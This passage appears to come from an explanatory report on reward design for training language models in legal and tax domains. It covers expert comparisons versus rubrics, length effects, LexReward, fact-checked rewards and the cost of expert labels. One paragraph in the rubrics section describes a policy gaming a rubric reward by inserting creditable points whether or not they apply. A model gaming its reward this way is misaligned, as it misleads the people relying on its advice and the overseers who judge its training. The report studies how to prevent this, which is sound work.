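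The researchers needed documents of known quality, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write excellent, good and intermediate versions for each task. The prompts set the level of six qualities, including completeness, precision and willingness to take a position. For each task, a lawyer either scored three documents against a rubric written by legal experts or compared pairs of such documents. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

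| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgements that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time for one judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Comparisons recovered the intended order much better and in less than half the time. The difference in the first row is so large because that row pools the judgements of all the lawyers who worked on a task, with about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels on each task. If 17 independent lawyers are each right 66.9% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time. Pooling rubric scores helped less, perhaps because the rubrics did not measure the qualities that the prompts had varied. When two documents were compared on a single criterion, they got the same number of points about three quarters of the time.

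Length accounts for much of this result. The better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons, so a rater who only counted words would have beaten the lawyers easily. To test how much length mattered, the researchers had Claude rewrite the lower-quality documents to be longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of their earlier pairs again, using the new versions. They preferred the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

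Suppose that being longer helps the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changes. The contribution of length is then

(70.3 − 43.7) ÷ 2 = 13.3 percentage points

and everything else contributes

(70.3 + 43.7) ÷ 2 − 50 = 7.0 points

If the documents had been equally long, the lawyers would have preferred the excellent one about 57% of the time. This is close to the 54.2% for rubric scores, but the two figures come from different samples, and the researchers did not repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. The 7-point margin above 50% is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 13.2 points.

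Yang and colleagues caution that this need not be a bias, because a longer document may contain more useful analysis. Some of the rewritten documents, being longer, may have been better than the excellent ones. Still, the reversal shows that a correlation of 0.908 can come largely from pairs in which the longer document is also the better one. Practising lawyers who compare long documents in a couple of minutes seem to rely on length to some extent, and the law professors may have done the same.

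The experiment also concerned quality in a broad sense, and none of the six qualities was simply whether the law was right. Rewarding a willingness to take positions could even favour a confident wrong answer. A rubric that doesn't help a grader tell excellent legal writing from good could still help the grader catch a missing exception, if the rubric's author thought to include that exception.

### Rubrics as rewards

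A rubric can also supply the reward for training a policy. An expert lists what a good answer to a question must contain and gives each item a number of points. An LLM judge marks each of the policy's answers against the list, and the total becomes the reward. A rubric for the home sale might look like this:

| Criterion | Points available | Confident answer | Hedged answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller fails the two-year test | 1 | 1 | 1 |
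| A job move can qualify for a partial exclusion | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The limit is probably $187,500 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The new workplace must be far enough away | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A recent earlier sale could change the result | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **8** | **1** | **8** |

An answer earns no credit for tone or length alone. The judge only has to recognise each point in the answer, because the expert has already put the necessary knowledge of tax law into the rubric. The expert also does this work once per question, while a comparison has to be repeated for every new pair of answers.

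Yang and colleagues cite studies in which policies trained on rubrics followed instructions better than policies trained with ordinary reward models. They also cite studies in which rubric-trained policies did better in medicine and science than policies trained on a judge's overall ratings. Much of this work assumes that a model can write a rubric from a reference answer about as well as an expert can. The evidence for that assumption comes from fields with unusually clear reference answers, and the assumption may not hold where lawyers disagree about the right answer.

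A policy can also learn to collect points without giving better advice. It might mention a partial exclusion in every answer about a home sale, even when the seller does not qualify. Deducting points for irrelevant or false statements discourages this, but the deductions can also distort the scores. When GPT-5.4 scored the documents in JudgmentBench, its deductions cancelled out the extra points that the better documents had earned, and its scores followed the intended order much better without the deductions. Longer documents may have given it more to deduct for. Removing the deductions hardly changed the human scores.

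### Separate scores for style, content and reasoning

A single reward lets good prose make up for bad law. Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, built three separate rewards for Chinese legal answers:

- **Style:** a program compares the answer's legal terms, subjective words, conjunctions, sentence lengths and common phrases with those in real court judgments.
- **Element:** an LLM judge scores from 0 to 1 how well the answer identifies the people involved, the facts, the statutes and the legal conclusion, then averages the four scores.
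- **Chain:** a program or an LLM judge assesses whether the steps of reasoning are complete, correct, in order and free of repetition. The program does this when the task prescribes the steps.

An answer that cites the wrong statute in perfect legal prose can get a high Style score, but it should lose points on Element. For each score, the researchers used it to choose the better answer in many pairs, trained a reward model on those pairs, and then used that reward model to train a policy with 8 billion parameters. The table compares these policies with one trained only to imitate good answers, and with others that had imitation training followed by training on a simpler reward. For Element and Chain, the simpler reward was based on whether the final answer was right. For Style, it was based on overlap with the wording of a reference text.

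| Training | Style (out of 10) | Element | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.32 | 60.62 | 55.99 |
| Imitation, then the simpler reward | 8.43 | 60.86 | 55.29 |
| Imitation, then the LexReward reward model | 8.54 | 66.66 | 56.40 |

The Element result is the most relevant to accuracy because the test compared the policy's answers with known charges, statutes, sentences and calculations. The policy improved by six points even though its reward model used no reference answers during this training. The policy did slightly worse at citing statutes than the one rewarded for correct final answers, but better on the other four tasks.

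Part of this gain may not come from separating the three scores. When the researchers used reward models to pick the best of five answers, a general Skywork model scored 68.04 on the Element tasks, while their own scored 66.32. Training a policy with the Skywork model might have produced a similar improvement, but they did not test this. The Element scores also depend on the judge's knowledge of the relevant law, because it has no reference answer. If that knowledge does not include an exception, the judge may give full marks to an answer that omits the exception.

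Cai and colleagues also merged the three reward models into one by adding up the changes that training had made to each. The merged model was almost as good on Element, but its accuracy on Style fell from 81.75% to 69.75%. Adding up the models' scores is simpler, but it brings back the original problem, because good style can again make up for poor content. One alternative is to count style only for answers whose content reaches a minimum score.

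### A factual check inside the reward

A developer can also keep the ordinary reward model and add a separate check of the facts. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, calculated the reward as

reward = preference score + factual score + instruction score

The last two terms apply only when a language model decides that the question requires them. Short programs compute the instruction score by testing requirements such as a word limit. For the factual score, a language model compares two answers and lists the facts they differ on. It then writes queries about those differences, gathers evidence from a search engine or its own knowledge, and scores each answer 0 or 1.

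Checking only the differences saves many searches. It can also catch errors of omission, as long as one of the answers contains the missing point. The two home-sale answers differ over the partial exclusion, so the system would look it up. If both answers left it out, the system would have no difference to check.

On the hard chat pairs in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, the ordinary reward model picked the right answer 34.6% of the time. The combined system, with GPT-4o mini doing the checks, picked it 60.2% of the time. When the researchers dropped the separate steps and had GPT-4o mini just score each answer for accuracy, the result on all the RM-Bench pairs they used fell from 73.1% to 54.0%.

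The combined reward also made a policy more accurate. Before this training, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 54.8% on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Training on pairs chosen by the ordinary reward model lowered the score to 51.6%, while training on pairs chosen by a version of the combined system raised it to 55.3%. On TruthfulQA, the score rose from 39.5% to 44.4% with the ordinary reward model's pairs and to 48.5% with the combined system's pairs.

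These results came from a system that relied on the language model's own knowledge. Adding a search engine lowered the overall benchmark score from 72.5% to 70.3%, and the score on difficult knowledge questions from 68.2% to 60.7%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the search results contained irrelevant or misleading material. In a version built on a smaller model, search raised the score on the knowledge questions but still slightly lowered the overall score.

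In the home-sale example, a search-based check could make the ranking worse. The reward model scored the right answer 0.24 points below the wrong one. If the search finds Publication 523 and the check adds 1 point to the right answer and 0 to the wrong one, the right answer leads by 0.76 points. If the search stops at the tax-tips page and those scores are reversed, the right answer trails by 1.24 points. A factual check therefore needs complete and authoritative sources, but a general web search often returns summaries.

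### The cost and depth of expert labels

The most obvious remedy is to replace lay raters with experts, and the cost depends mainly on how carefully the experts check. Yang and colleagues valued the 242 hours of work in their study at $48,500, or about $16 per judgement, counting $1,000 an hour for lawyers at large firms and $125 for the others.

InstructGPT's rankings cover about 33,000 prompts. A lawyer paid $125 an hour to make one quick comparison per prompt, at the median of 1.9 minutes, would take about 1,050 hours and cost roughly $130,000. At 25 minutes per pair, the rate for the checked pairs in Huang and colleagues' legal benchmark, the work would take 13,750 hours and cost about $1.7 million. A developer who pays only for quick comparisons gets an expert's first impressions, which may depend on answer length much as a lay rater's do.

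Experts also disagree with one another. In JudgmentBench, a lawyer's choice between two quality levels matched the majority choice of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time, although they usually saw different versions of the documents. The physicians in *CQA-EVAL* agreed well on whether an answer was correct but poorly on whether it communicated the risks. Such disagreement makes it hard to write a rubric that every expert would accept.

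Experts may not be able to put all their standards into words either. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who had scored business proposals for qualities such as innovation and market size. The researchers adjusted a language model to imitate each expert's scores, using the expert's professional background and, in some versions, the scoring criteria the expert had described. Adding the criteria made the imitation worse for seven of the nine experts and better for one.

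The technique may have been bad at using written criteria, and the experts described their criteria after scoring. Market potential is also more subjective than most questions of tax law. But the result is a reason to test a rubric before training on it, by checking whether its totals agree with the same experts' careful verdicts on new answers.

It is less clear how deep the expertise must be. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had five people with advanced degrees, four of them specialists in computer science, judge long research reports on computer science. Some questions were assigned at random, and the experts chose or wrote the others themselves. How deeply an expert knew the topic affected their verdicts. Hwang and colleagues conclude that an overall preference is good enough for comparing whole systems, but that judging a particular quality,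 such as whether a report covers everything it should, requires explicit questions about that quality and annotators with the right expertise.

To catch an omission, a rater needs to know the subject well enough to notice what is missing. An ordinary tax preparer would probably think of the partial exclusion for a job move, but the question about how New York treats a partner with several tax credits may need a specialist in state business tax. A developer could have specialists recheck a sample of the generalists' verdicts, then pay for specialists only on the kinds of question where the verdicts change.

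### Matching the remedy to the obstacle

If raters lack expertise, the most promising remedies bring in knowledge from someone who has it. An expert can write the rubric or label the pairs, and a debate may alert the rater to the missing rule. The freelancers' results suggest that more research time helps these raters much less. Quotations also help them less than they appear to, because a lay rater cannot tell which passage has been left out.

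Quotations work better when raters are short of time. A tax preparer who knows that exceptions exist can check a quoted page of Publication 523 far faster than the whole guide. Listing the differences between two answers also saves work. So does a rubric, because the rater no longer has to decide each time what a complete answer contains. Paying raters by the hour also helps if they know what to look for.

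None of these remedies supplies a fact that the raters were never given, such as the distance to the new job. If the policy had that fact, the developer can show it to the raters too. If it did not, the developer can reward answers that ask for the distance or state how the result depends on it, as the fourth criterion in the home-sale rubric does. Raters would need explicit instructions to value conditional answers, because lay readers otherwise tend to mark hedged answers down.
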